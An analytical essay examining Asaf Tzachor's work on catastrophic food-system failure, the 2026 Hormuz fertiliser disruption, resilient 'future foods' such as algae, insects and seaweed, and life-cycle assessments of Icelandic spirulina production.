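# Asaf Tzachor on Catastrophic Food-System Risk, Future Foods and AI in Farming

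## How the global food system could fail, in Tzachor's account

Asaf Tzachor is a food-security researcher at Reichman University in Israel. He did much of his work on catastrophic risk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. There he studied how the system that feeds most of humanity might break down, and what people could eat if it did. He led one project on food security and catastrophic risk and another on AI in food supply chains. According to CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), he took a doctorate in engineering sciences at University College London, worked in clean technology, then spent several years in government overseeing environmental science and technology programmes worth $500 million. He traces his interest to fieldwork in fragile states, where he watched people degrade the ecosystems they lived on for short-term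 profit.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives it. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A famine that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. Systemic risk arises from how the parts of a system depend on one another, so that one failure can spread to the whole. A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next, often across sectors or borders. In a reinforcing feedback loop, a change has effects that increase it further. For example, melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice.

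### Four pathways

Tzachor argued in *Down the Hunger Spiral*, a 2019 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that farming is eroding the conditions it depends on. The problem starts with concentration, as four crops (wheat, maize, rice and soybean) occupy roughly half of the world's cropland and a limited number of countries export them. Feeding a growing population that eats more meat means expanding and intensifying this system, and expansion uses up the forests and water that harvests need and destabilises the climate.

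Tzachor attributes this to feedback and illustrates it with four diagrams, each captioned "a dynamic hypothesis". In system dynamics, the branch of modelling that deals with feedback, a dynamic hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how a system behaves that still needs testing, usually by simulation. The essay contains no simulation and no estimates of how strong the links in the diagrams are.

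One pathway connects diet to warming. Over fifty years, daily intake of protein and other nutrients from animal products rose by 33 per cent in high-income countries and by 116 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. To feed the livestock, farmers clear forest and plant more of the same few crops. By Tzachor's figures, farming and its supply chains emit about a third of all human greenhouse gases. The resulting warming sets off physical feedback loops. Ice melts and the planet reflects less sunlight, thawing permafrost releases methane, and burning forests return their carbon to the air (two months of Alaskan fires in 2017 emitted about as much carbon dioxide as Belgium does in a year). These loops make warming worse but don't, by themselves, reduce harvests.

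Fisheries could also collapse. Carbon dioxide acidifies the ocean, meltwater changes its salinity, and cold-water fish decline, as they appear to be doing in the Mediterranean. Fishing fleets add to the damage. Of 600 marine stocks that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) monitors, Tzachor lists 58 per cent as fully exploited and 31 per cent as overexploited. Fleets fish a fully exploited stock to its limit, but it can stay at that limit for a long time. Fish supply 17 per cent of animal protein on average and as much as half in some developing countries. In Bangladesh, 71 per cent of households eat fish and 2 per cent eat meat. About 50 million people get jobs and income from the sector, and Tzachor thinks a collapse could push many of them to migrate.

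Warming also threatens food production, storage and transport. Plant pathogens survive better and spread further in warmer conditions, and livestock diseases such as bluetongue and Rift Valley fever may intensify. Storms wreck farms, silos and ports. Cyclone Nargis flooded 783,000 hectares of farmland in Myanmar in 2008 and killed about 122,500 draft animals. Hurricane Harvey cut rail services to Texas ports in 2017 and halted grain exports from the region. Rising seas endanger port terminals, and ships carry about 80 per cent of world trade by volume. Tzachor calls such cases anecdotes, which seems fair, since each was a regional disaster that the world's food supply absorbed.

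The remaining pathway, from crop failure to migration and conflict, is the one he follows all the way round.

| Link | What the essay offers for it |
|---|---|
| Warming lowers yields | Data: a 2012 study put the loss from changed weather between 1980 and 2008 at 5.5% for wheat and 3.8% for maize |
| Weaker yields cut supply and raise prices | Assertion |
| High prices set off unrest | Data: the food crisis of 2007–2008 kindled unrest in 61 countries and violent riots in 23 |
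| Scarcity drives migration, and migration a political backlash | Forecast |
| Instability discourages investment in farm infrastructure | Assertion |
| Neglected farms suffer more from bad weather, and more crops fail | Assertion |

Two of the six links have numbers, and both sets need careful reading. The wheat and maize losses are measured against what farmers would have grown in an unchanged climate, and world production of both crops still rose over those years. The unrest figures, which Tzachor takes from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), cover a period when the food crisis had become entangled with a financial crash.

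There is no data on the links that would close the loop, though it is plausible that governments in turmoil neglect irrigation. Whether the loop matters depends on its strength. Suppose a crop failure of size 1 leads, through its political effects, to a further failure of size *g* some years later. The total damage is then 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.2, the loop adds a quarter to the original loss. If *g* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something else stops it. Tzachor's comparison of the food system to a serpent eating its own tail suggests the second case, but the essay gives no estimate of *g* to show which case applies.

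### The objection that food is not the weak point

Tzachor and several colleagues, most of them at Cambridge, returned to the idea in a later paper on climate change and catastrophic risk. They described a "global systems death spiral" in which damaged ecosystems reduce food production, hunger contributes to political breakdown, and this breakdown damages ecosystems further because monitoring, governance and property rights fail. This partly fills the gap in the 2019 loop. The team could point to research that ranks conflict and instability among the leading drivers of biodiversity loss.

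John Halstead, a researcher who later wrote a long report on climate risk, objected in an online discussion of the paper. He wrote that yields of almost all crops had risen by 200 per cent since 1980 while the world warmed by about 0.8°C. That figure is too high for cereals, whose average yield has roughly doubled, but his point still holds. He cited projections that 5°C of warming would reduce yields of major crops by up to 20 per cent, and forecasts that yields would grow by 25 to 150 per cent by 2050. On the paper's other stresses, he argued that phosphate reserves would last for 300 to 400 years and that soil erosion might reduce potential yield by 10 per cent by 2050. He added that farming is about 4 per cent of world GDP, so a rich enough world could pay for desalination if it had to.

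Another participant, who had studied the question for German policymakers, broadly agreed. This participant expected unequal vulnerability and access to cause famines in some places, but did not expect a global food shortage. The participant was still very worried about civil strife and migration.

One of Tzachor's co-authors replied that the paper had acknowledged the rise in productivity but was about the vulnerability of food supply to rapid, global disruption. On this view, a catastrophe is a hazard plus the way it cascades through connected systems, so whether climate change is itself a catastrophe is the wrong question. The critics accepted the point about cascades but still thought the paper overstated the direct risk to food. Halstead ended by saying that the food system would be much less vulnerable in future than today, and that some other event would have to do "99% of the work".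 He had also asked for a probability over the next 30 or 80 years. The co-author promised to consult a colleague on food, but the exchange ends without an estimate.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different quantities. Halstead's evidence concerns a rising trend, which is compatible with one terrible year. The reply is about such a year, but it doesn't identify what would cause one or how likely that is. Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, went on to argue that even extreme warming would not destroy global agriculture. In his view, average food consumption per person would be higher than today even at 4°C of warming, to which he gave about a 5 per cent chance on current policy. He conceded that the models behind such estimates leave out tipping points.

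### How much food, and for how long

An argument that the food system is vulnerable needs a threshold, or any bad harvest will count as a sign of collapse. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining a global catastrophic food failure (GCFF) as a food shortage so large that it overwhelms the ability of governments and markets to respond. A GCFF begins quickly, lasts for several years, and removes 5 to 10 per cent or more of global food supply. Tzachor is the fifth of the paper's nine authors, so the definition shouldn't be credited to him alone.

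The group lists several possible triggers. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 could put soot, dust or sulphate particles high in the atmosphere, where they could block sunlight and make farming fail almost completely. Extreme weather could hit several of the main grain regions at once and cut yields by more than 10 per cent. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north, could collapse and halve the land suitable for wheat and maize. Trade in fertiliser, fuel and machinery could break down, which might reduce staple crops by up to 40 per cent. A summary of the paper also lists AI as a possible cause.

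This idea is sharper than the hunger spiral, and partly different. In Tzachor's 2019 account, the food system undermines itself. Farming's emissions do affect the weather and ocean circulation, but disasters that block sunlight, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, start outside the food system. Its fragility makes the harm worse when they happen.

Wescombe and colleagues also give probabilities, which Halstead did not get in 2021. The forecast chance over the century is more than 10 per cent for each of three events: a large climate-changing eruption, a nuclear war, and an AMOC collapse. If the three were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

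That is the chance of a trigger, and the chance of famine is smaller because the trigger would also have to cut food supply past the point where anyone could cope. A nuclear war might involve few weapons and little soot, and governments might ration well or divert animal feed to people. The likelihood of the triggers is also disputed. Halstead reports model estimates of a 1 to 5 per cent chance of AMOC collapse at 4°C of warming, though he thinks they are probably too low.

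*The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (*Earth System Dynamics*, 2026), by Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, helps show how unusual a 5 per cent loss would be. They used FAO records for 1961 to 2023 and converted the major crops of 197 countries into calories. For each year, they fitted a smooth trend through the seven years on either side and measured the shortfall as (harvest − trend) / trend. They counted a year among the largest shocks only if the harvest had also fallen from the year before.

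A global shortfall above 5 per cent happened once in 63 years, in 1988. It was just over 5.5 per cent, and drought in the United States was the main cause. The country grew around 20 per cent of the world's crop calories, and its production fell by 29 per cent that year. That is a loss of almost 6 per cent of the global total, so one country's drought can account for the whole shock. Large losses are much more common at smaller scales. Some continent lost 5 per cent or more every 1.8 years on average. Countries' losses in their worst years averaged 29 per cent, and Botswana's was 80 per cent. Good harvests elsewhere mostly offset these losses, because parts of Africa, the Middle East and South America tend to have good years when the big producers have bad ones.

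The record therefore contains no GCFF, only a single year that reached the bottom of the GCFF range. Jehn and colleagues say this too, and look further back for precedents. During the Second World War, food available per person worldwide fell by between 5 and 12 per cent. They also warn that the buffer fails if a single cause hits every region at once, as a volcanic or nuclear winter would. Two of the paper's five authors, Jehn and Nico Wunderling, also worked on the GCFF paper, so it isn't an independent check. The data are public, though, and the main result counts against the view that collapse is close.

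Using a 5 per cent shortfall as the threshold can overstate or understate the danger. Only about 55 per cent of crop calories reach people directly, and much of the rest feeds animals, so a society willing to slaughter its herds would have more food available than production figures suggest. But the price crisis of 2007–2008 brought unrest in 61 countries without a global shortfall of 5 per cent. A modest shortage can raise prices sharply, and people riot when they can't afford food.

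In 2021, Tzachor, Lara Mani and Paul Cole also proposed that even moderate volcanic eruptions could do global damage if they struck where shipping lanes, undersea cables and air routes crowd together, as they do around Taiwan and the Strait of Malacca. The eruption would start the disruption, which would then spread through trade.

### Hormuz, 2026

In 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's fertiliser trade passes. The closure is a fair test of a general claim Tzachor made in his CSER interview five years earlier, that reliance on a limited number of commodity trading routes is one of the food system's hazards.

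The first effects were on fertiliser. S&P Global estimated that 29 per cent of world trade in urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, and nearly half of the trade in sulphur were at risk, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks*. In the first half of the year, urea prices reached their highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. In September, more than six months into the conflict, IFPRI found that shipments out of the Gulf were still largely halted, Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026) reported for Reuters in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*.

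By June, the shock had reached farms, and farmers around the world were delaying planting, according to Alvaro Lario, head of the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development, in The Irish Times' *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war* (2026). Lario said that "hunger is driving conflict and conflict is driving hunger," a circle like the one in the 2019 essay. In October he said that the disruption was beginning to affect harvests, according to The Yeshiva World's *GLOBAL FOOD SUPPLIES*. Crop prices had reached a three-year high by July, but Prior (2026), in *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High*, also blamed attacks in the Black Sea and extreme weather, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the Hormuz closure caused.

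There are warnings of hunger but, so far, no count of the people affected. A UN official told Reuters in October that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless the US and Iran agreed within weeks to let fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz. In mid-November the UN was still asking them to do so, and a senior official estimated that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*).

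Meanwhile the FAO was forecasting the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026. A fertiliser shortage this season reduces the next season's harvest, so most of the damage, if it comes, will fall in 2027. EconoTimes also reports an 83 per cent chance of a historically strong El Niño at the end of 2026. Jehn's group worries about this sort of coincidence, where a second, unrelated shock adds to the first.

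For now, the case supports half of the argument. A blockage in one strait affected farming on other continents within months, through prices and planting decisions, but it hasn't cut world supply by anywhere near 5 per cent. The harm expected so far is the kind the German policy researcher described, in which the world has enough grain but the people who need it can't afford it.

### Catastrophic or existential?

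Losing 5 to 10 per cent of the world's food for several years, with no one able to make up the shortfall, would be serious harm on a global scale, so a GCFF is by definition a global catastrophe. There is a decent case that one could happen, because the estimated fall in food per person during the Second World War lies within that range and several of the triggers are plausible. It is much less clear whether the slow spiral described in 2019 could cause a GCFF without an outside trigger, and Halstead's yield figures are evidence against it.

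The evidence for an existential claim is thin. Tzachor opens *Down the Hunger Spiral* by suggesting that agriculture may bring about the demise of modern civilisation, but the worst outcome he describes is billions of people suffering various forms of malnutrition. That would be horrifying, but people could recover from it. Neither the four pathways nor the GCFF definition includes a step from famine to permanent collapse. Halstead's best guess for the indirect existential risk from climate change, through war between great powers, is about 1 in 100,000. This estimate is rough and excludes eruptions and nuclear wars with other causes. Tzachor may not mind if the existential case is weak. When CSER asked what motivated him to work on existential risk, he cited the 700 million people who were undernourished at the time.

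## Why future foods are supposed to withstand shocks

If the world lost much of its harvest to a shock, people would need food whose production hadn't failed for the same reason. Tzachor's candidates are what he calls future foods, which include microalgae such as chlorella, spirulina (a cyanobacterium usually grouped with the algae), mycoprotein (a fungal protein that Quorn sells as a meat substitute), the larvae of flies and beetles, molluscs, and seaweeds such as sugar kelp. Other researchers had already recommended these foods as nutritious and sustainable. In *Future Foods For Risk-Resilient Diets*, Tzachor, Richards and Holt (2021) argued that they could also keep supplying essential nutrients through a systemic disturbance.

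The work is a four-page comment in the journal *Nature Food*. Catherine Richards, an engineer, and Lauren Holt, a sociobiologist, both worked with Tzachor at CSER. The University of Cambridge's *Kelp, maggots and mycoprotein among future foods that must be mass-farmed* reports that the three drew on about 500 published papers, and Putka's *Algae, house-flies, and 4 other weird foods scientists say are the future* reports that they did two years of fieldwork. Ahituv (2021), who interviewed Tzachor for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, called the result a meta-analysis, but she meant a survey of the literature, with no statistical pooling of results. She also reported that the team required each system to be closed, modular, able to run on renewable power and ready to deploy at once. Since the team picked the systems for their resilience, the conclusion that they are resilient partly reflects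 how they were chosen.

### The argument

Field crops and livestock are exposed to weather, pests and trade disruption. The Cambridge summary lists droughts in North America, African swine fever, locusts in East Africa and COVID-19 travel restrictions. Putka adds the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that spread to more than 100 countries in four years. This premise is sound for particular crops and places but weaker for the world as a whole, because good harvests in some regions have usually made up for bad ones in others.

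Tzachor then argues that raising yields does not make the food system less exposed to shocks. By Ahituv's account, research on wheat, maize and rice improves yields by about 1 per cent a year, which Tzachor likens to rearranging the chairs on the Titanic. He is right about the proportion lost, since a drought that destroys a fifth of a crop does so whether the field yields three tonnes or six. But the higher-yielding field still has 4.8 tonnes left, compared with 2.4, so higher yields do provide a cushion unless a growing population consumes the extra food. His argument also does not cover breeding for tolerance of drought or cold, which would reduce the share of the crop that a drought destroys.

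TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, summarises three design properties that are meant to help future foods withstand shocks. Closed environments let growers control conditions and keep contaminants out. Modular design lets them add units as needed and confines a malfunction to one unit. A polycentric food network, meaning many local production sites with short supply chains, reduces reliance on international trade.

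Tzachor gave Ahituv the example of replacing one wheat field that yields 100 tonnes of protein with ten units in ten places, each producing 10 tonnes. Suppose every site has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The average loss is 10 tonnes either way, but with one field there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, while with ten independent units the chance of losing half or more is about 0.16 per cent.

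This arithmetic holds only if the units fail independently. If all ten draw power from one grid, and the grid has a 5 per cent chance of a long failure, the chance of losing everything is at least 5 per cent however many units there are. Ordinary farming is already modular in this sense, since wheat grows on millions of separate fields, but one drought can hit thousands of them together. Tzachor's argument must therefore rest mainly on enclosure, which helps only if the enclosed units don't share some other weakness.

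The last premise is that the foods are nutritious enough to matter. Chlorella contains all nine essential amino acids, along with iron, zinc and B vitamins. Tzachor suggests that Pacific islands, where many pregnant women are anaemic, could grow it as a source of iron. Some of the figures cited for these foods are less convincing. Ahituv reports that 40 tonnes of urban waste can yield 14 tonnes of fly larvae in a month, enough protein for about 2,500 people. That is roughly 190 grams of larvae per person per day, and they would have to be about a third protein to provide 60 grams of it. Fresh larvae are more than half water, so the estimate looks too generous unless the 14 tonnes is a dry weight.

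According to Putka, Tzachor's team accepted in its comment that some regions lack the energy to light and heat bioreactors and insect nurseries, that these systems need fertiliser and other supplies, and that plastics or toxins could contaminate sea farms. The need for money, technical expertise and constant monitoring is another obstacle. The team left out cultured meat because it was too new, used too much energy and wasn't yet profitable. In TED's *Insects, fungi and algae* (2021), Tzachor added that the facilities could increase greenhouse gas emissions unless they ran on renewable power.

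### What enclosure protects against

Food systems rarely face "a shock" in general. Taking five of Tzachor's systems through five specific shocks gives a mixed picture.

| System | Drought | Crop disease | Closed borders | Loss of sunlight | Loss of electricity or fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp-lit algae | Little effect, unless power is hydroelectric | Little effect | Works until parts or nutrients run out | Works while power lasts | Fails |
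| Sunlit algae in closed vessels | Little effect | Little effect | Works until parts or nutrients run out | Growth falls | Pumps stop, or growth stops |
| Mycoprotein | Sugar supply may shrink | Sugar supply may shrink | Fails if sugar is imported | Sugar supply shrinks | Fermenters stop without power |
| Insects | Depends on feed | Depends on feed | Works on local waste | Less feed, more heating | Heating and ventilation stop without power |
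| Kelp | No direct effect | No direct effect | Works for coastal communities | Uncertain | Still grows, but is harder to dry |

Tzachor told Ahituv that the more a system relies on the weather or natural sunlight, the more vulnerable it is. Algae grown in lamp-lit vessels come closest to his ideal, but unlike a wheat field, they need electricity every day. They also need pumps, sensors and replacement lamps, which could be as hard to import as grain in a trade crisis.

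Mycoprotein and insect farming have a more basic difficulty, because both the fungi and the insects need feed. The fungi live on carbohydrates, and if these come from wheat or maize, a drought raises the price of their sugar. Flies can live on waste, but people throw away less food when it is expensive. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, cite work implying that a tripling of food prices would cut waste after harvest from 24–29 per cent of food to about 6–10 per cent. An insect farm would therefore lose much of its feed when people most needed the insects. Crowding one species into a building also lets any disease that gets in spread easily.

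Algae grown in enclosed systems still need nitrogen. Protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen by weight, so the 60 grams a person needs each day contain almost 10 grams of it. Chlorella and spirulina can't take nitrogen from the air, so growers have to supply it. A closed vessel may waste less fertiliser than a field, where rain washes some of it away. Noble (2026), in *Transforming the global food system for environmental sustainability and food security*, treats this year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a demonstration of the food system's fragility and lists novel foods among five responses. But algae grown on imported urea would still have been exposed to that closure.

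So the trade would benefit a town with frequent droughts and dependable geothermal power, but leave a town with adequate rain and daily blackouts worse off.

### Food after a nuclear winter

García Martínez and colleagues review research on what they call resilient foods, much of it by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that helped fund the review and to which three of its four authors belong. Their standard is harder to meet than the 2021 comment's. A food must be able to feed a significant share of humanity, keep up production during a catastrophe, and expand before the world's food stocks run out, which would take about six months.

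The review covers two kinds of disaster. The first is a nuclear, volcanic or asteroid winter, in which the loss of sunlight cuts staple crop production by about 90 per cent in the worst modelled case. The second is a global loss of infrastructure, in which electricity and industry fail. Crops still grow, but their yields drop by 35 to 48 per cent without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery.

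The best response depends on the disaster. The most effective early measures make better use of existing food and crops rather than introducing new foods. Animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops. In a severe nuclear winter, giving feed and biofuel crops to people, along with rationing, less waste and careful use of stocks, could raise the food available from 15 per cent to 51 per cent of what humanity needs.

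Among the ways of producing more food, seaweed stands out for speed. Growers need little more than ropes, buoys, anchors and boats. One model has production reaching the equivalent of 45 per cent of human calorie demand in less than a year after a nuclear war, although it simulates a tropical red seaweed, not sugar kelp. Iodine limits how much untreated seaweed a person can eat, and rope-making would have to expand too. Simple plastic greenhouses might cover about 30 per cent of demand after the first year. The costs vary enormously:

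| Food | Approximate cost of one person's calories for a day |
|---|---|
| Seaweed, at $0.50–1 per dry kilogram | $0.40–0.90 |
| Sugar from wood and crop residues | $0.43–0.91 |
| Protein from bacteria that eat methane | $1.65–2.81 |
| Mealworms | $4 |
| Mussels, oysters and other bivalves | $2.50–10 |
| Food grown under artificial light | Hundreds of dollars |

Companies sell mealworms at that price now, but the figures for wood sugar and methane protein come from models of factories that no one has yet built at such speed. The review calls for trials. Still, the gap between the top and bottom rows is so wide that large errors wouldn't close it.

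If infrastructure fails as well, most of the industrial options become unusable. People would then have to rely on saving food and on simple methods, such as grazing cattle on grass and crop residues, growing seaweed on ropes, and pressing edible protein from leaves. According to the review, current photobioreactors would not remain a source of food after such a collapse.

Tzachor and García Martínez disagree about artificial light. Tzachor's team counted "enclosed, modular facilities that use an artificial light source" among the best options, as reported in Popular Science's *Maggots and algae could be the sustainable snacks of the future*. The ALLFED review by García Martínez and colleagues leaves artificial light off its list because of the cost. The best lamp-lit algae systems turn about 2 per cent of their electricity into food energy, compared with more than 10 per cent for bacteria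 that feed on hydrogen. At 2 per cent, a daily diet of 2,100 kilocalories takes about 120 kilowatt-hours, and feeding everyone that way would take more than ten times the electricity the world now generates. The review allows for local exceptions, such as a far northern region with plenty of power and no access to trade.

Estimates are more favourable for algae grown in open ponds or simple sunlit vessels. A wet slurry from ponds might cost as little as $0.70 per dry kilogram, although drying it or making it fit to eat could cost far more. The most suitable coastal sites could in theory produce 588 million tonnes a year, more than the world's projected protein demand in 2050. These estimates assume normal sunlight, and open ponds lack the control that Tzachor values.

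The two approaches also differ on trade. Tzachor imagines communities that feed themselves, each "a type of modern autarkic farmstead". García Martínez and colleagues think keeping trade open is paramount. They cite an estimate that if food trade stopped in a severe nuclear winter, famine would affect 32 to 85 per cent of people even with several resilient foods in production. Local production is a sensible precaution against port closures, but few places could rely on it alone.

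### A supplement or a staple?

Much of the disagreement disappears if future foods are meant to prevent malnutrition in ordinary years. Someone short of iron might need only a few grams of chlorella a day. At the 2 per cent efficiency above, growing 10 grams under lamps would take a little over 2 kilowatt-hours, which many places could supply. Tzachor told Popular Science that his team was mainly concerned with nutrient deficiencies and that people would go on eating conventionally grown vegetables, fruits and legumes. That is a more modest claim than the one in the Cambridge summary, in which future foods eradicate malnutrition worldwide. It is also more modest than Tzachor's remark to Ahituv that the food system should "be severed" from wars and financial crises.

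Later reviews support the modest version of the claim. *From yield to nutrition* describes algae and insects as complements to crops, and says that energy and capital costs limit the growing of staples indoors. *Beyond Compliance* warns against assuming that future foods are safer, healthier or more sustainable, because each technology has its own hazards.

People are also more likely to accept future foods in small amounts. For those who don't want to eat maggots, Tzachor suggests grinding the larvae and adding them, along with processed algae, to pasta, burgers and energy bars. This may work for insects, but algae are harder to hide. Spirulina's intense green colour limits its use in bread, snacks and drinks, according to *Spirulina in food?* from CCMAR, a Portuguese marine research centre. *Microalgae as Novel Food Resources* names off-flavours as another barrier. Bianca Wassmann, a consumer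 researcher quoted by the trade magazine Protein Production Technology, says that no messaging can make up for a product that tastes wrong. Hungry people are presumably less choosy, but a small amount mixed into a loaf can add vitamins without adding many calories.

### Sage's objection

In *Challenging high-tech solutionism in an era of polycrisis* (2024), the food-policy scholar Colin Sage objects to the way people promote novel foods. He uses "solutionism" for the habit of describing a problem so that it fits the technology on offer. If the problem is a shortage of protein, a tank of microbes solves it. But the tank may make matters worse if the problem is that poor people can't afford a decent diet while a few companies control seeds and grain, because companies can patent the microbes. He also worries about cocoa growers and upland livestock farmers, whose products the new foods would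 replace, and about losing the pleasure and culture of eating.

Most of Sage's detail concerns precision fermentation, which uses microbes to make particular proteins, fats or flavourings, and the claims of its best-known advocate, the journalist George Monbiot. Even there, the energy figures are disputed. One study of a Finnish producer found that a kilogram of microbial protein powder takes 18 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while the critic Chris Smaje puts it at 65. Tzachor's list, by contrast, consists mostly of whole organisms, several of which people have eaten for centuries. Sage cites the 2021 comment for the point that new technologies can reduce malnutrition and make the food system more resilient.

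Tzachor had in effect replied three years earlier. He told Ahituv that the systems could free people from a "hierarchical, centralized and discriminatory food system", with engineers, cooks, farmers and consumers running local facilities together. He told TED that local people would operate small units, in contrast with the large corporations that dominate farming. Sage prefers agroecology, which combines ecological farming with local participation. It may well make farms hardier and fairer, but its crops still grow outdoors and would fail in a nuclear winter.

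The reply is weaker on ownership. A small photobioreactor in a basement can still depend on a distant company for its algal strain, spare parts and software. Tzachor says who should control the systems but not how to ensure it. The systems are also expensive, as he concedes, which favours firms with capital. On this point, Sage's criticism also applies to algae and insects.

### The commercial record

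Companies must stay in business through ordinary years for their farms to be running when a disaster comes, and several prominent ones have failed. Plenty, an American indoor-farming company, filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025. Ÿnsect, a French mealworm producer that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, went into liquidation that December. These failures suggest that investors' money isn't enough to make such farms profitable while cheaper crops are available, but they don't show that enclosed farms can't withstand drought.

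*A review on techno-economic assessment of Spirulina* cites an analysis in which an algae production plant with 80 cubic metres of photobioreactors pays for itself in a little over six years, but only under specific operating conditions. The review also warns of substantial costs for energy, labour and nutrients. In October 2026 the Danish company Algiecel opened a plant that increased its algae production capacity about fivefold, according to Framtiden's *デンマークのAlgiecel、Novonesisの酵素製造拠点にて微細藻類の生産量を約5倍に拡大* (2026). Unlike the community-run units Tzachor had in mind, the plant is inside a Kalundborg enzyme factory owned by Novonesis, a large biotechnology company.

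## What the Icelandic Spirulina studies show

Growing food under lamps makes most sense where low-carbon electricity is plentiful, and Iceland generates more of it per person than any other country. Vaxa Technologies grows spirulina there, beside the Hellisheidi geothermal power station near Reykjavik. Since 2022 Tzachor has co-written four studies of Vaxa's facility, which quantify claims that the 2021 comment made only in general terms.

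### How the plant works

Tzachor, Smidt-Jensen and colleagues (2022) describe the whole process in *Environmental Impacts of Large-Scale Spirulina (Arthrospira platensis) Production in Hellisheidi Geothermal Park*. The spirulina grows in closed vessels called photobioreactors, here flat 180-litre panels grouped in units of 80. Blowers push air through the liquid to stir it and to feed the spirulina extra carbon dioxide from the geothermal park. Red, blue and ultraviolet LEDs light the panels day and night. About half the lamps' electricity turns into heat, so cold water from the park runs through heat exchangers to keep the culture near 31°C.

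Each day the operators move about 15 per cent of the culture to a rotating sieve. They wash the spirulina, pasteurise it with waste hot water from the power station and pack it, then filter the leftover liquid and return it to the panels. The product is a wet paste, 61 per cent water and about 27 per cent protein. The plant can make 150 tonnes of paste a year, or roughly 60 tonnes of dry matter.

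Wet and dry weights are easy to confuse in these studies. A kilogram of dry spirulina takes 139.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, including 122 for the lamps. A kilogram of paste is only 39 per cent dry matter, so it takes 54.48 kWh. The assessment originally gave 137.9 kWh for the paste, apparently the dry figure with two digits swapped. Tzachor, Smidt-Jensen and colleagues (2022) changed this to 54.48 in a correction a month later. The carbon results stayed the same because the team had already used the lower figure to calculate emissions.

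Being next to a power station makes the plant efficient but also fragile. One direct line from the station supplies all its electricity, and the same park provides its cooling water, heat and carbon dioxide. If the station shut down, the lamps, blowers and cooling would all stop. Geothermal stations also have to be near volcanic heat, which is a weakness in a food source meant to withstand eruptions.

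### Vaxa's part in the research

Much of the evidence comes from the company, Vaxa Iceland. *The Potential Role of Iceland in Northern Europe's Protein Self-Sufficiency* (Tzachor, Richards and colleagues, 2022) models Icelandic protein supply using proprietary data from the plant. In a later study of vitamin B12, the researchers thank Vaxa Iceland's general manager for free access to information and list grants from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, an Icelandic technology fund and Eurostars, a European research programme.

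Isaac Berzin, Vaxa's chief technology officer, also has personal ties to the researchers. He wrote a 2017 paper on microalgae with Tzachor and William Moomaw, who is a co-author of the newest study of the plant. Vaxa has a commercial interest in the results. VAXA Technologies announced the B12 finding and a new line of spirulina supplements together in *Groundbreaking Study Reveals Enhanced Natural Vitamin B12 Production in Spirulina* (2024). None of this makes the figures wrong. Outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but they would need Vaxa's cooperation to check the measurements.

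### Is the spirulina carbon neutral?

A life cycle assessment adds up the resources used and emissions caused in making a product, within stated boundaries. The 2022 assessment runs from the production of the inputs to the factory gate. It measures emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the greenhouse gases emitted.

| Item | Kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kilogram of paste |
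|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.460 |
| Construction materials and lamps | 0.201 |
| Nutrients | 0.028 |
| Cleaning agent | 0.004 |
| Emissions before the credit | 0.693 |
| Credit for carbon the spirulina absorbs | −0.702 |
| Published total | −0.008 |

The assessment takes its figure for beef, 99.48 kg of emissions per kilogram, from Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek's 2018 survey of the environmental impacts of food. It concludes that replacing a kilogram of beef with a kilogram of Spirulina paste saves about 100 kg of emissions.

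The claim that the spirulina is carbon neutral depends entirely on the credit. Tzachor and his co-authors justify the credit on the grounds that the power station would otherwise have released the gas. But people who eat the paste breathe out most of its carbon as carbon dioxide, and microbes in sewage release much of the rest, so the gas still reaches the air, only a little later. The accounting leaves this out because it stops at the factory gate. By the same method, a wheat farmer could claim a credit for the carbon in a loaf of bread. Without the credit, the total is about 0.69 kg, which is still less than 1 per cent of the figure for beef.

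The difference matters when companies use the paste to offset other emissions. A patent application for Vaxa's spirulina suggests that bakeries could add it to bread to offset the emissions from baking. Even at the published −0.008 kg, a bakery would need 125 kg of paste to offset one kilogram of carbon dioxide.

Tzachor's team wrote that its land, water and energy figures "suffer no uncertainty" because they came from a working plant. Four years later, Tzachor, two of his original co-authors and others used the same data and got a much higher footprint, 4.19 kg per kilogram of paste (Smidt-Jensen, Røgild and colleagues, 2026, *Life Cycle Assessment of Phycocyanin Food Colorant Production from Spirulina (Arthrospira platensis)*). They attribute the increase mainly to using a figure for average Icelandic electricity instead of the power station's own.

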